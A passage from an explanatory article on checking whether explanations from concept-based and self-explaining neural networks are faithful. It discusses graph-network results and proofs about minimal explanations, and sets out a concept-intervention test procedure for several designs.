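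The results apply to explanations of a network's final layer, which is linear. SURF doesn't cover earlier layers, and the study didn't test self-explaining networks. Researchers also can't use a low SURF error to tell whether a network relies on wheels or roads if the two occur together in every test image, because a calculation based on either would give the same scores. They still need images that contain one without the other.

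### Evidence from self-explaining graph networks

Graph neural networks analyse data made of nodes and connections, such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as connections. Many self-explaining versions select a small part of the graph as the explanation and predict from that part. Others compare the graph with learned prototypes and highlight the parts that match. These explanations are pieces of the input rather than concepts, but the same question arises about designs that are supposed to be faithful automatically.

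*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compares the explanations of four self-explainable graph neural networks with random explanations of the same size, using two measures. The first is how often keeping only the explanation changes whether the network's answer is correct. A low value suggests that the explanation is sufficient. The second is how often removing the explanation changes this, and a high value suggests that the explanation is necessary.

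The table shows some of the results. The values in brackets are for a random part of the graph. The molecules are labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. The artificial graphs contain either a house shape or a ring of five nodes.

| Network | Data | Change when only the explanation is kept | Change when the explanation is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | Molecules | 29% (21%) | 16% (20%) |
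| PIGNN+P | Molecules | 7% (20%) | 33% (22%) |
| PIGNN+P | Artificial graphs | 59% (50%) | 1% (50%) |
| PIGNN+T | Artificial graphs | 21% (57%) | 58% (56%) |

PIGNN+P's explanations were better than random ones on the molecules but worse on the artificial graphs, even though it classified every artificial graph correctly. Some results, including GISST's on molecules, varied widely between the five training runs, and Christiansen and colleagues present the study as preliminary. On another set of molecules, one network had an almost perfect score, but so did random parts of the graph, so the study's comparison with random explanations was essential.

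They suggest that explanations from the prototype networks may be faithful to the prototypes but become inaccurate when translated back into nodes and connections. The same could happen with concepts. An explanation may correctly describe how a bottleneck uses concept 17, while the picture or name for concept 17 misrepresents what activates it.

Training itself can cause problems. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analysed common training losses for networks that predict from a selected part of the graph. They proved that these losses are lowest when the explanation is the smallest part of the graph that gives the same answer, assuming that the classifier is perfectly accurate and each connection is either in the explanation or out of it.

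Such explanations may not distinguish between very different rules. One classifier might check whether a graph has any connection, and another whether every node has one. Both answer yes for a triangle, and a single connection is a smallest explanation for both answers. A user could not tell from this explanation that the second classifier had checked all three nodes.

The smallest explanation can also have a faithfulness score of zero. Azzolin and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity into one score, which is zero if either is zero. Suppose the classifier checks only whether there is any connection, and the explanation shows one side of the triangle. Removing that side leaves two others, so the answer doesn't change and the necessity is zero. The explanation is still true in that this side alone would be enough for the answer. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is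 wrong or that several parts of the input were each enough for the answer.

For tasks that depend on whether a certain pattern is present, however, Azzolin and colleagues proved that when the pattern is found, the smallest explanation is also sufficient, whatever other parts of the original graph are added back.

### A test procedure for each design

For any design, testers can first compare the outputs on images where properties that usually occur together appear separately. They can then replace the values of single concepts and groups of concepts, both with zero and with values from other real images, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes to concepts that the explanation rates as unimportant. Finally, they can edit the property that a concept is named after in the image and check whether both the concept's value and the answer change.

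A side branch needs an additional step, because changing its output can't affect the main network. The tester has to change the hidden representation that both use. If a concept value is a weighted sum u · h of the hidden representation h, then

h′ = h − (u · h / ‖u‖²)u

sets it to zero with the smallest possible change. The tester then runs the network's final layers on h′. In the wheels and roads example, h = (1, 1) and u = (1, 0), so h′ = (0, 1). The road number is unchanged and the network still answers "car", which reveals that it doesn't use the concept. With a nonlinear concept encoder, the tester would have to search for a small change that lowers the concept value.

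| Design | What to change | What a pass would show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Concept values, then the same values rounded, with the final classifier retrained | The listed concepts affect the answer, and the classifier needs little beyond yes or no | Whether the values respond to the named properties, and whether they encode the class together |
| SENN | Concept values with the weights fixed, then the weights with the values fixed | The answer depends on the values as well as on the weights | What information from the image the weights add |
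| LCBM | On-off values, then embeddings swapped between images in which the same concepts are on | The answer depends mainly on which concepts are on | Whether any remaining effect of the embeddings fits the concepts' names |
| Side branch, including FLINT when the predictor decides | The shared hidden representation | The main network's answer depends on features that the concept encoder also uses | Whether the network combines them as the explanation describes |
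| FLINT when the interpreter decides, and VisCoIN's own prediction | Concept values, with the weights fixed | The answer depends on the concepts that have high relevance | Whether the names are right, and whether the original classifier works the same way |
| Post-hoc explanation of a frozen classifier | Hidden activations or edited images, run through the frozen classifier | The classifier's own answer depends on the concepts | Whether other concepts explain the answer equally well |
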